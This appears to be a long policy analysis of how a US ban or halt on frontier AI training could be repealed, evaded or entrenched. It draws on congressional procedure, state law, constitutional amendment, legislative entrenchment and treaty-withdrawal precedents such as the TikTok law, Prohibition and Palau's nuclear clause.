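| For the halt | Either | 290 representatives and 67 senators, to override a veto | 146 representatives or 34 senators |

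The most likely threat to the halt is a president who campaigned against it and whose party controls both houses. Each party has held the presidency and both houses at least three times since 1993, but only the Democrats have had 60 Senate votes, and only briefly. As long as the 60-vote practice held, 41 determined senators could have blocked the repeal of a ban after almost every election of the past three decades.

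The 60-vote requirement for legislation rests on the Senate's own rules, and a majority can change how the Senate applies them. Democrats ended the requirement for most nominations in 2013, and Republicans ended it for Supreme Court nominations in 2017. If a majority did the same for legislation, a president who opposed the halt would probably have enough votes in Congress to repeal it at some point in twenty years. A Senate majority that badly wanted frontier AI might end the requirement in order to repeal the halt. Ending it would also make a halt easier to pass, and easier to restore after a repeal.

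The Senate already has some ways around the 60-vote threshold. One is a budget reconciliation bill, which needs only a simple majority, but each provision must affect spending or revenue in more than an incidental way. In 2017 Republicans used such a bill to cut the tax penalty for not having health insurance to zero, while leaving the legal requirement to have it in place. If a halt relied on a tax on large training runs, Congress could cut that tax to zero in the same way. Prison terms would be much harder to remove through reconciliation.

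The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets simple majorities in both houses cancel a recent agency regulation if the president signs the resolution. If an agency tightened the compute limit in the last months of an administration that supported the halt, the next Congress could cancel the change within weeks. It could not use this procedure on a limit written into the statute.

If the law imposing a halt had an expiry date, supporters would have to pass a renewal to keep it, and opponents would not have to repeal anything. A majority in either house could block the renewal, and so could 41 senators or a president whose veto Congress could not override. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed a federal AI evaluation programme with a similar clause, under which it would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, according to BillTrack50.

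### What became of earlier laws

In October 1992, George H. W. Bush signed a statute limiting US nuclear tests. He disliked the limits, but Congress had attached them to a spending bill that also funded a particle accelerator in his home state of Texas. The law stopped all tests for nine months and then allowed up to 15 over about three years, but Bill Clinton conducted none. From 30 September 1996, it banned all tests unless another country tested after that date.

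India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, which ended the 1992 US statutory ban on testing under its own terms. When the Senate rejected the test ban treaty the following year, neither a statute nor a ratified treaty prevented a president from testing, but presidents kept to the moratorium as a policy. On 30 October 2025, Trump announced that he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Three days later, the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the tests would not involve nuclear explosions. If Trump had wanted explosions, he would not have needed Congress to repeal the ban.

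Legislators might want a similar trigger in a halt statute to answer the complaint that only Americans obey. But under the 1992 law, tests by two countries that had never joined the moratorium permanently ended the American ban. A single large training run in a country outside a halt agreement could end an American AI halt in the same way.

Congress wrote a better model in 1990, when it added a title on ozone to the Clean Air Act. The title carries out the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which the Senate had approved by 83 votes to 0. The title itself bans production of the most damaging chemicals after set dates, whether or not the United States belongs to the protocol. If the statute and the protocol conflict, the stricter rule applies. The Environmental Protection Agency can speed up the phase-out but has no general power to slow it down. The national security exemption covers only four named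 chemicals, and the president must use it consistently with the protocol.

The ozone title has lasted 36 years, through the terms of several presidents who opposed much environmental regulation. No president has tried to leave the protocol, though, so whether the title would stand without it is untested. Manufacturers also had substitutes to sell, which made the ban easier to accept.

In 2006, a federal appeals court held that decisions the ozone protocol's members had made after ratification were not binding law in US courts. Under that ruling, if the technical body in the MIRI draft lowered the compute threshold, American companies could keep using the old one until Congress, or an agency with authority from Congress, changed the domestic rule.

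New Zealand's nuclear-free law of 1987 has lasted even though a simple majority in the country's single-chamber parliament could repeal it. The act bans nuclear weapons from New Zealand's territory and nuclear-powered ships from its ports, with prison terms of up to ten years. The United States had already suspended its defence obligations to New Zealand over the policy. The opposition National Party fought the bill but accepted the ban in March 1990, months before winning an election. In 2004 its leader, Don Brash, reportedly told visiting US senators that the ban would be gone by lunchtime if his party took office. He lost the next election, and later National governments kept the law.

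Public support explains this record better than legal form does, but the statute may have helped. To end the policy, a government would have had to introduce a repeal bill and defend it in parliament, whereas it could have dropped an executive policy much more quietly. New Zealand also gave up little technology, while a country keeping a halt would probably give up more as time passed.

In Canada, opposition parties passed the Kyoto Protocol Implementation Act in 2007 against the wishes of Stephen Harper's minority Conservative government. The act required the environment minister to publish yearly plans for meeting Canada's emissions target under the protocol. The government published plans that would miss the target. An environmental group sued, and the courts held that judging the plans was a matter for parliament.

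After the Conservatives won a majority in 2011, the government gave notice that December that Canada would leave the Kyoto Protocol. Daniel Turp, a law professor, argued in court that the Kyoto Protocol Implementation Act forbade this, but a judge ruled that the act had not removed the government's power to withdraw. Parliament had already repealed the act in June 2012, as part of a budget bill of more than 400 pages. The repeal took effect months before Canada formally left.

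The Canadian act was a weak test of legislation because it imposed duties only on a hostile government and did not forbid any company to emit anything. A halt statute that required an agency to "implement the agreement" could fail in much the same way, whereas a direct criminal ban would at least expose companies to prosecution. But Harper's majority in parliament could have repealed a direct ban too.

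### Disabling a ban without repealing it

The 2024 law on TikTok shows that a president hardly needs Congress to make a statute ineffective. The law required app stores and hosting companies to stop serving TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold the US business by 19 January 2025. It passed as part of a larger package, by 360 votes to 58 in the House and 79 to 18 in the Senate, and the Supreme Court upheld it unanimously two days before the deadline. The law took effect on Joe Biden's last full day in office, and he left enforcement to his successor.

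Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department on his first day not to enforce the law for 75 days. He extended the suspension with four more orders that year. The law allowed only one extension, of up to 90 days, and only if the president certified that binding agreements for a sale were in place. Attorney General Pam Bondi wrote to the companies that they had broken no law and that the department was permanently giving up any claims against them. A sale closed in January 2026, a year late.

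The law still had some effect in the meantime. A company that ignored it risked fines of $5,000 per user, which for 170 million American users comes to $850 billion. Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their app stores until mid-February 2025, when they had written assurances from Bondi. Other companies resumed hosting the app within hours, after a promise from Trump. AI developers might split the same way. The government usually has five years to bring a federal charge, so a company that trained a banned model under one president could face prosecution under the next. Congress could lengthen this period to cover two full presidential terms.

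A president could still remove much of that fear with pardons. The president can pardon any federal crime once someone has committed it, and companies can be pardoned as well as people. In March 2025, Trump pardoned both individuals and the company that owns the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. A pardon cannot cover future training runs, so developers would have to trust the president to issue one afterwards. Pardons also don't protect against state prosecution or private lawsuits for damages.

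Waivers are another risk. A 1995 act required the United States to move its embassy in Israel to Jerusalem by 1999, but let the president postpone the move for six months at a time on national security grounds. Presidents of both parties signed waivers for more than 18 years. A halt statute with a similar clause would let a president permit military or "national security" training runs indefinitely.

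Congress can weaken a ban without repealing it by restricting the money for enforcement. Marijuana remains illegal under federal law, but since 2014 annual spending acts have barred the Justice Department from using money to interfere with state medical marijuana programmes. A federal appeals court stopped prosecutions on that basis in 2016, but warned defendants that Congress could restore the money and expose them to prosecution again. A president can encourage Congress to weaken a ban this way by requesting a very small enforcement budget.

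Courts rarely make a government enforce a law. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should normally not review an agency's decision not to act. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), it held that two states had no standing to demand more immigration arrests. To prepare for an administration that opposed the halt, Congress would have to let people outside the administration enforce it. The Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue polluters, but a person who sued because they feared AI would struggle to show the concrete injury that federal courts require.

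The False Claims Act, a law against fraud on the government, offers a way around that problem by letting private people sue on the government's behalf and keep up to 30 percent of the money recovered. The Supreme Court held in 2000 that such plaintiffs have standing because the government has in effect given them part of its own claim. A halt statute with a similar provision would give engineers who knew of a secret training run a strong financial motive to sue their employer. This approach is legally risky, since a federal judge in Florida ruled in 2024 that these suits are unconstitutional. Congress would also have to limit the government's usual power to get such suits dismissed.

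### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the American bill that comes closest to a halt. It would permanently ban the development and deployment of superintelligence. According to Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, people who broke the ban or the bill's pause would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution.

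The bill would also pause work on less powerful systems, Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, if they were trained with at least 10^25 operations, ten times the limit in the MIRI draft. The pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

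The permanent ban and its prison terms would bind a hostile successor most firmly, because withdrawing from an international agreement would not end them and lifting them would take an act of Congress. But the bill's definition of superintelligence could let an unwilling government avoid enforcing the ban. One test is whether a system beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. Officials could keep finding that the latest system fell just short, and a defendant could argue that the words were too vague for a criminal conviction. The number of training operations is easier to measure, but the bill uses it to decide which systems fall under the pause and the later charter requirement, not to define superintelligence.

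The pause would be easy to end. A hostile president could fill the department with supporters of rapid development and have them issue permissive rules and declare the conditions for ending the pause met. The same officials would then decide who got a charter. If the president instead left the department without staff, the pause would remain law, but few people would be left to enforce it.

Sanders's earlier *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. Senate in March, would give Congress more control. It would stop the construction of large AI data centres until Congress passed laws meeting a list of conditions, including a law that "expressly terminates the moratorium". No official could lift the moratorium by declaring a task complete. A later Congress could ignore the conditions and repeal the whole act, but it would have to do so openly.

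According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the superintelligence bill would also require the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. This duty would hardly constrain an unwilling president, who could send a junior diplomat to a few meetings and report that talks had failed. Courts would be very unlikely to supervise the negotiations. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would impose a pause even without an agreement, which makes it more durable but harder to pass.

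Sanders and Casar's bill had little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Every unpassed bill dies when that Congress ends on 3 January 2027. They could reintroduce it in the next Congress, which Democrats will control, but Trump could veto it until January 2029.

### FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three narrower federal proposals that would regulate frontier AI without banning it. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

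| Proposal | Main sponsors | What sets it apart | How a hostile administration could weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards | Not use the power to block models |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Approve every application |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside companies, and power to limit how fast capabilities grow | Set loose limits, or none |

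The MONITOR Act has the best default if the government does nothing, because a developer would have no approval and could not lawfully release its model. Under the other two, government inaction would mostly leave developers free to continue. But MONITOR requires a licence only for release, and a company could gain a great deal from a powerful model it used only internally.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a halt, because the regulator could order companies to limit capability growth or the resources they put into development. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Most of the measures would take effect after 18 months, but the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt development almost immediately. Because the Act would allow the regulator to set limits but not require it to, a new administration could relax them without asking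 Congress.

The draft's liability rules might hold up better. They would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and a president cannot use a pardon to cancel a private claim for damages. But such claims would usually come after the harm that a halt is supposed to prevent.

### State laws as a second layer

State governments could enforce their own bans while a hostile president neglected the federal one. A president cannot repeal a state law, dismiss a state prosecutor or pardon a state crime. California, New York and Illinois already have frontier AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None bans training, but they give state officials some experience of supervising frontier AI companies.

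A ban on training inside California would mostly push training into other states. A ban on selling the resulting models in California might work better, because few AI companies could afford to lose that market. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law that forbids the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, even if farmers raised them elsewhere. A similar law could forbid the sale of AI services that use models trained above the halt's limit. It would do little about a company that kept its model for internal use or sold it only to the armed forces.

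Congress can override state AI laws with an ordinary statute, because federal law prevails over state law. It has considered doing so several times. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws until the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. A House draft of June 2026 would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could override all three state laws on frontier developers. A Senate draft would also have overridden state laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

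Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September asking for a federal minimum that states could exceed. By December the politics had shifted toward their position, and none of the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills would override stronger state laws.

A president has weaker tools than Congress for overriding state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, but an executive order cannot cancel a state statute. His lawyers, or a successor's, might have a better argument after the country withdrew from a halt agreement. In 2000 the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that penalised companies for doing business with Burma, because it interfered with the sanctions policy that Congress had given the president to manage. A state that openly tried to enforce an agreement the country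 had left would invite a similar challenge, so it would do better to justify its ban as protection for its own residents.

States could also pass trigger laws that take effect only if the federal ban ends. Several did this with abortion bans before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022. Congress could repeal the federal halt and override the state bans in the same bill, so the state laws would add little protection against a hostile majority in Congress. They would be much more useful against a president who lacked the votes for repeal and stopped enforcing the federal law.

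## The case for a constitutional provision

A hostile majority in Congress could end the federal and state bans on large training runs, but it could not repeal a ban in the Constitution, which ranks above treaties and statutes. A constitutional amendment could also settle who may give notice of withdrawal from the treaty, a question the Supreme Court has never decided.

### What an amendment takes

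Congress proposes an amendment by a two-thirds vote in each house, and 38 of the 50 states must then ratify it. (States can also demand a convention to propose amendments, but none has ever been called.) The president has no veto. Repealing an amendment takes the same steps, so if every member voted, ending a constitutional halt would require 290 representatives, 67 senators and 38 states. Any 13 states could keep the halt in place even if all of Congress voted to repeal it, and the 13 least populous states have about 4 percent of the country's people.

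The same 13 states could also keep the halt out of the Constitution. Neither party usually controls close to 38 state legislatures, so supporters would need both parties. The most recently proposed amendment to be ratified lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971, and ratification took only about 100 days. Congress has proposed two amendments since then, and both failed. One of them, the Equal Rights Amendment for women, had been ratified by 35 states when its deadline passed.

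Many other countries make amendment easier.

| Country | Usual requirement for amending the constitution |
|---|---|
| United States | Two thirds of both houses and three quarters of the states |
| Germany | Two thirds of both houses |
| Austria | Two thirds of the votes in the lower house |
| Norway | Two thirds of parliament, with an election between proposal and vote |
| Palau | A majority of voters nationally and majorities in three quarters of the states |
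| China | Two thirds of the National People's Congress |

China's threshold for amending its constitution does little to constrain the Communist Party. In March 2018, two weeks after the party published its proposal to remove the two-term limit on the presidency, the National People's Congress approved the change by 2,958 votes to 2. A halt clause in China's constitution would therefore give the United States very little extra assurance.

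### Palau's nuclear clause

Palau is a small Pacific country that the United States used to administer for the United Nations. Its first constitution, in force from 1981, required a three-quarters vote in a referendum for any agreement allowing the use, testing, storage or disposal of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons (Constitute, *Palau 1981 (rev. 1992)*).

The United States wanted a Compact of Free Association, under which Palau would govern itself and receive aid while the US took charge of its defence. The aid came to about $450 million, and US forces would have access to land in a crisis, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Palau Islanders Vote an End To Last UN Trust Territory*. The US also insisted that its ships and aircraft could visit without disclosing whether they carried nuclear weapons, which brought the compact under the 75 percent rule.

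| Date | Question | In favour | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 February 1983 | Compact | 62.1% | Below 75% |
| 4 September 1984 | Compact | 67.1% | Below 75% |
| 21 February 1986 | Compact | 72.2% | Below 75% |
| 2 December 1986 | Compact | 66.0% | Below 75% |
| 30 June 1987 | Compact | 67.6% | Below 75% |
| 4 August 1987 | Lower the threshold | 73.3% | Palau's Supreme Court declared it void |
| 21 August 1987 | Compact | 73.0% | Below 75% |
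| 6 February 1990 | Compact | 60.8% | Below 75% |
| 4 November 1992 | Lower the threshold | 62.4% | Passed |
| 9 November 1993 | Compact | 68.4% | Passed |

The clause delayed the compact for more than ten years, although a majority voted for the compact every time and voters faced a lot of pressure. At one vote observed by Cultural Survival, an indigenous rights group, traditional chiefs stood in plain view in some of the "Yes" camps near the polls, and every voter the group's observers spoke to felt under great pressure.

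Palau's Supreme Court also struck down the result of the vote on the August 1987 proposal, even though 73 percent of voters had approved it. International IDEA's *Issues in relation to which referendums are mandatory at the national level* records that Palau's legislature may propose an amendment only with the support of three quarters of the members of each house, and the proposal had not reached that level.

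But the compact passed with less support than it had received in two of its defeats. The drafters had required 75 percent approval for a nuclear agreement, but amending that rule took only a national majority and majorities in three quarters of Palau's states. A halt clause that sets a special threshold should require the same threshold for its own amendment. Palau's government could also keep holding votes on the compact, which passed after seven defeats.

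### Prohibition

The Eighteenth Amendment is the closest American precedent for a constitutional halt, because it closed a large and profitable industry. From January 1920 it banned making, selling and transporting "intoxicating liquors". In 1930 Morris Sheppard, a Texas senator who had sponsored it, said repeal was about as likely as a hummingbird flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail.

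The United States repealed Prohibition on 5 December 1933, less than 14 years after the ban took effect. Many Americans had ignored the law, criminal gangs had grown rich from it, and the Great Depression made the lost jobs and taxes harder to accept. Opponents of the ban won the 1932 election decisively. Congress proposed repeal in February 1933 and sent it to specially elected state conventions instead of the legislatures, where supporters of the ban were stronger. Three quarters of the states ratified it within ten months.

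Congress loosened the ban on alcohol before the states had ratified its repeal. The amendment did not define "intoxicating", so a 1919 statute had set the limit at 0.5 percent alcohol. In March 1933 Congress raised the limit for beer to 3.2 percent by an ordinary majority, and brewers were selling it legally by April, eight months before the constitutional ban ended.

State governments had stopped enforcing Prohibition even earlier. The Eighteenth Amendment gave Congress and the states "concurrent power" to enforce it, but New York repealed its enforcement law in 1923 and left the job to a small force of federal agents. It might still be wise to copy the phrase in a halt clause, because it would give state prosecutors a constitutional basis for acting when a president hostile to the halt would not, and Congress could not easily take that power away.

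A halt should be easier to enforce than Prohibition because people could make alcohol at home, while training a frontier model takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. But the economic pressure for repeal could be much stronger, particularly in a recession.

### Germany and Austria

Germany put a debt limit in its constitution in 2009. It capped the federal government's structural deficit, meaning its borrowing adjusted for the state of the economy, at 0.35 percent of GDP. The Constitutional Court enforced the limit in November 2023, when it cancelled €60 billion in borrowing authority that the government had moved from a pandemic budget to a climate fund. The coalition parties quarrelled over how to fill the gap, and their government collapsed a year later.

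In March 2025 Germany's parliament loosened the country's constitutional limit on government borrowing in less than three weeks. Friedrich Merz had just won an election in which his party defended the limit. Then Donald Trump quarrelled publicly with Ukraine's president, which made Germans doubt American protection. Days later, Merz and his likely coalition partners proposed to exempt most defence spending from the limit and to borrow €500 billion for infrastructure. The lower house agreed on 18 March by 512 votes to 206, 23 more than it needed, and the upper house followed three days later.

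Merz used the outgoing parliament because two parties outside his alliance had won just over a third of the seats in the new one, enough to block an amendment. The two-thirds rule affected his timing but did not prevent the amendment. A credible report that another country was secretly training a powerful AI system could bring rival parties together just as fast. Norway requires an election between an amendment's proposal and the final vote. That rule would protect better against such a rush, but it would also slow a government that had good reason to leave the halt.

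Austria has had a constitutional ban on nuclear power for 27 years. In November 1978, 50.5 percent of voters rejected the opening of a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, and parliament banned nuclear power by ordinary statute the next month. In 1999 the lower house voted unanimously to put the ban in a constitutional act, which also forbids nuclear weapons on Austrian territory.

Austria's ban on nuclear power has faced little pressure. The country gets most of its electricity from hydropower and can import the rest, and no large party wants reactors. The ban had already lasted two decades as an ordinary statute when it became constitutional law in 1999. Constitutional rank probably did less to preserve the policy than public agreement did, but the order of events is worth copying. A government could ban large training runs by statute immediately and seek an amendment once the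 major parties had accepted the ban.

### When the meaning moves

Article 9 of Japan's 1947 constitution renounces war and says the country will never maintain "land, sea, and air forces". Its text has never changed, yet Japan has had Self-Defense Forces since 1954, and in 2014 the cabinet decided that they could sometimes fight to defend an ally.

American constitutional law can change in the same way. Prakash and Sunstein (2025), in *Radical Constitutional Change*, describe periods when Americans rejected apparently settled principles as mistaken or even illegitimate. Once unthinkable ideas can also become respectable without yet becoming law. A president who opposed a constitutional halt could nominate Supreme Court justices willing to read the clause narrowly. With five such justices on the Court, the president would not need 38 states to ratify a repeal.

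### How long constitutions last

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton found in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007) that written constitutions have lasted only 17 years on average since 1789. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, reports that only half last more than 19 years. A halt of several decades would therefore outlast the typical constitution.

These averages include many countries with coups and revolutions, so they are a poor guide to the United States, whose constitution dates from 1789. Western European constitutions lasted about 77 years on average up to 2001. But a halt agreement would need members from all over the world, and some of them would probably replace their constitutions while it was in force.

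Elkins and colleagues see ambitious leaders as a main threat to constitutions, along with wars and other crises. They also find that constitutions last longer if many groups took part in adopting them, if the text is specific, and if it is fairly easy to amend. Ginsburg and Melton later applied this to Norway, whose constitution dates from 1814. The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) reports that only 14 of about 900 national constitutions ever enacted had reached the age of 100, and that the two scholars thought Norway's had survived chiefly because it was so easy to change.

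Constitutions that are easy to amend survive because governments can remove clauses that no longer suit them, and the clause establishing the halt might be one of those removed. If that clause is nearly impossible to amend, however, a government under enough pressure may ignore it or replace the constitution.

Scholars also disagree about whether strict amendment rules prevent amendments. In 2015 Ginsburg and Melton compared 790 past and present constitutions and found that the formal rules had no statistically significant effect on how often countries amended them. They thought a country's habits mattered more, since some countries treat amendment as routine and others as almost improper. Other political scientists find fewer amendments where the rules are stricter.

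Part of the disagreement arises because the strictness of amendment rules is hard to measure. A two-thirds rule is a serious obstacle if two hostile parties are the same size, but not if one party holds 70 percent of the seats. In the United States, both the rules and political habits make amendment difficult, so a halt clause would probably be very hard to repeal by formal means. The same clause would be much weaker in a country that amends its constitution every year or two.

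The law professor Mila Versteeg and the political scientist Emily Zackin question whether most constitutions are meant to be hard to change. They studied democratic constitutions, including those of the American states, and found that many are detailed and often revised. The drafters of these constitutions control officials by giving them precise instructions and updating those instructions. A precise compute limit would fit well in such a constitution but would look strange in the short and rarely amended US Constitution.

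A high threshold for change also works less well when opinion drifts steadily in one direction. Suppose the constitution limits training compute, two thirds of parliament must agree to raise the limit, and voters want a slightly higher limit every year. At first, the most cautious third of parliament can block an increase. Eventually some of that third want a higher limit too, and parliament raises it as far as two thirds will accept. After that, the limit goes up about as often as it would under majority rule, but always several years behind what most voters want. Those years could still be valuable if researchers used them to make AI safer.

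### A statute that protects itself

Congress might try to get some of this protection without state ratification by passing a halt statute that requires a two-thirds vote to repeal. US courts reject such clauses because one legislature cannot bind the next. In *Newton v. Commissioners* (1879), Ohio had "permanently established" a county's seat of government in the town of Canfield and later moved it. The Supreme Court allowed the move, reasoning that each legislature has the same power as the one before. The Court would probably apply the same principle to a rule that tried to bind later Senates, according to FindLaw's *Can the Senate Bind Itself So That Only a Supermajority Can Change*, though it might refuse to hear the case.

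The best-known defence of self-protecting statutes is Posner and Vermeule's *Legislative Entrenchment* (2002). They use the example of a statute that bans bicycles in a park and requires a two-thirds vote to repeal the ban. This has an apparent loophole, because a later majority could repeal the two-thirds requirement first. They answer that the requirement can cover itself as well as the ban, a protection that Palau's constitution lacked.

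Posner and Vermeule argue that nothing in the Constitution forbids such a statute. Article V, which sets out the amendment process, covers changes to "this Constitution" and does not mention statutes. They see no good reason to let Congress pass a law that expires on a fixed date but forbid one that takes extra votes to repeal. They also compare entrenchment to government contracts, which later governments must honour or pay damages for breaking.

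Posner and Vermeule's main practical argument is that entrenchment lets a government make believable promises to people whose cooperation it needs. Lenders may accept a lower interest rate if a later government cannot easily repudiate the debt. China might similarly accept stricter inspections if it knew that Congress could not end the American ban by a bare majority. Posner and Vermeule argue that a later Congress would be acting illegally if it ignored an entrenchment clause, but they take no position on whether courts should enforce one.

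John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport made the main case against laws that stop later legislatures from acting in 1995. Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part II)* (2013) quotes their argument that such a law works as a constitutional restraint, which Congress can create only through the amendment process. Otherwise, a party that controlled Congress for two years could write its whole programme into something like a constitution without any state's approval.

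Roberts and Chemerinsky (2003), in *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation*, rely instead on the clause that lets each house set its own rules, which they read as giving every new Congress full control over how it passes laws. They also worry that a short-lived radical majority could lock in its policies. Other critics object that the dead should not govern the living.

The law professor Michael Doran thinks the constitutional arguments for and against letting one Congress bind a later one both assume what they set out to prove. As he points out in *Legislative Entrenchment and Federal Fiscal Policy* (Doran, 2018), allowing it reduces the later Congress's power, and forbidding it reduces the earlier one's. The Constitution's clause on each house's rules does not specify which Congress should yield.

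Doran has a more practical objection, which is probably decisive. Congress itself judges whether it has validly passed a law. If a later majority repealed the halt by 51 votes to 49 and declared the repeal valid, nobody else could overrule it. The two-thirds clause would work only as long as later majorities chose to respect it.

Congress has come close to trying to entrench a policy through an ordinary statute. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 created a board to propose cuts in the growth of Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. The cuts would take effect automatically unless Congress found equal savings. The act barred both houses from considering weaker alternatives, and the Senate could waive that bar only with 60 votes. Hahn, Davis and Liu (2017) explain in *The Independent Payment Advisory Board (IPAB)* that Congress regards such procedures as ordinary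 house rules even when they are in a statute. The House simply suspended the act's procedures for itself at the start of 2013, 2015 and 2017.

Congress abolished the board in February 2018 as part of a budget act. Lopez and Sandefur (2018) celebrated the repeal in *Kudos to Congress for Repealing IPAB!* The act passed the House by 240 votes to 186, well short of two thirds. The Senate's 60-vote rule was never really tested, because 71 senators voted for the act and no president had appointed anyone to the board.

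Later Congresses sometimes defer to an earlier one. In 1871 Congress declared that the United States would make no more treaties with Native American nations, and every Congress since has respected this, Doran notes. But Congress also set limits on its own spending in 2011 and relaxed them in 2013, 2015 and 2018. Those limits conflicted with what most members wanted to do each year. A halt would probably conflict with members' wishes too, at least once AI companies and the armed forces were pressing for larger models.

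In November 2022, New Zealand's parliament voted for a self-protecting clause that would have required 60 percent of its members to approve any later privatisation of water services. Lawyers objected that a bare majority was trying to keep later majorities from changing an ordinary policy. RNZ's *Greens pull Three Waters support, citing lack of protection against privatisation* (2022) reports that Labour, which had supported the Green Party's clause, voted to remove it about two weeks later.

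Oakley, in *Enforceability of Entrenchment Provisions in Aotearoa New Zealand*, argues that two unwritten rules have developed for entrenchment clauses. The clauses should protect only the fundamentals of democracy, and they should require a 75 percent majority. Entrenching a ban on AI training would break the first rule.

Passing the halt by a supermajority would be a compromise that meets part of the objection to bare majorities. Rappaport and McGinnis (2003), in *Symmetric Entrenchment*, argue that entrenchment is generally desirable only if passing the measure also required a supermajority. They think the higher bar would produce better laws, which would make up for the danger of being stuck with them. A halt passed by two thirds of each house would satisfy this test. Later Congresses would still have to accept the entrenchment clause, but they might find it harder to dismiss as one party's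 trick.

### Drafting an AI clause

A halt amendment could be a single sentence: "No person or government in the United States shall train an artificial intelligence system with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations." The threshold comes from the MIRI draft. A judge could apply this rule without defining intelligence, and a developer could not plausibly claim to have misunderstood it.

A computing threshold written into the Constitution would date quickly. If better methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability each year, then after ten years a system that now takes 10^24 operations to train would take about 10^21. That is below the level at which the MIRI draft requires developers to report a run. The draft's ban on research into more efficient training would slow this down but probably not stop it. The draft also lets a technical body lower the threshold, whereas lowering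 one in the Constitution would require 38 states to ratify another amendment. The Seventh Amendment, for example, still guarantees a jury in federal civil suits over more than twenty dollars, a figure set in 1791.

The alternative is to replace the number with a word: "No person or government in the United States shall develop superintelligence." This version would not go out of date, but judges would have to resolve the same kind of vagueness as in Sanders and Casar's bill. They might have to compare a system with human experts across hundreds of tasks, and they might get the case only after the developer had finished training it. Congress could also define the word narrowly by statute, as it did with "intoxicating" in 1933.

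A better clause might set the number and the rule for changing it: "Congress may lower this limit by law, but may raise it only by a vote of two thirds of each house." Unlike a two-thirds rule in a statute, this one would be plainly valid, because it would be part of the Constitution. The Fourteenth Amendment provides a precedent. It bars people who broke an oath to the Constitution by joining a rebellion from holding office, but lets two thirds of each house lift the bar. The clause would let Congress lower the limit as training methods improve and would stop a bare majority from openly loosening it.

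A hostile majority could still try to weaken the provision by redefining its terms. Posner and Vermeule imagine a legislature that gets around its bicycle ban by declaring that bicycles made after 1900 are "shmicycles". Congress could define a training run as ending whenever the developer pauses the computers for a day, so that a company could stay under 10^24 operations per run while training the same model for years. The courts would have to decide whether this was a fair definition or an evasion, just as they would with the word "superintelligence".

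## How other countries' law governs leaving a treaty

No matter how tightly the United States bound itself, a halt would last only if the other main parties also stayed in the treaty. Most governments need less domestic approval to leave a treaty than to join it, though they rarely leave. Schmidt, in *Damaged Relations*, counts 572 unilateral exits and 74,255 ratifications between 1945 and 2010, or about one exit for every 130 ratifications.

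*Separation of Powers, Treaty-Making, and Treaty Withdrawal* (Verdier and Versteeg, 2019) is the broadest comparison of the domestic rules, covering 101 countries from 1815 to 2013. In the 1970s, the executive could leave a treaty without the legislature in 89 percent of countries, according to the study's figures as reported in McLachlan's *The assault on international adjudication and the limits of withdrawal* (2019). That share has since fallen to 72 percent, so about 28 of the 101 countries now restrict the executive. Germany is still among those that do not. Its parliament must approve important treaties, but under settled case law the government can withdraw from them without parliament's approval, although some German scholars now dispute this.

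Helfer (2019), in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*, identifies 39 countries whose constitutions address parliament's role in leaving a treaty. Moldova's parliament decides on every exit. Estonia's decides on several kinds, including exits from treaties that required a change in Estonian law, as a treaty halting frontier AI almost certainly would. The count of 39 may be too low, because some other countries require parliament's approval by ordinary statute rather than in their constitutions. But Swaine points out in *International Foreign Relations Law* that Verdier and Versteeg did not check whether governments obey the rules.

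Zuccari (2026), in *The African States' Practice of Withdrawal*, read the constitutions of all 54 African countries and found the same trend towards involving parliaments in withdrawal. He also found that African governments have been leaving treaties more often, especially in the past four years. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger left the West African economic bloc ECOWAS together in January 2025. All three had military governments that had taken power in coups, so no elected parliament could object.

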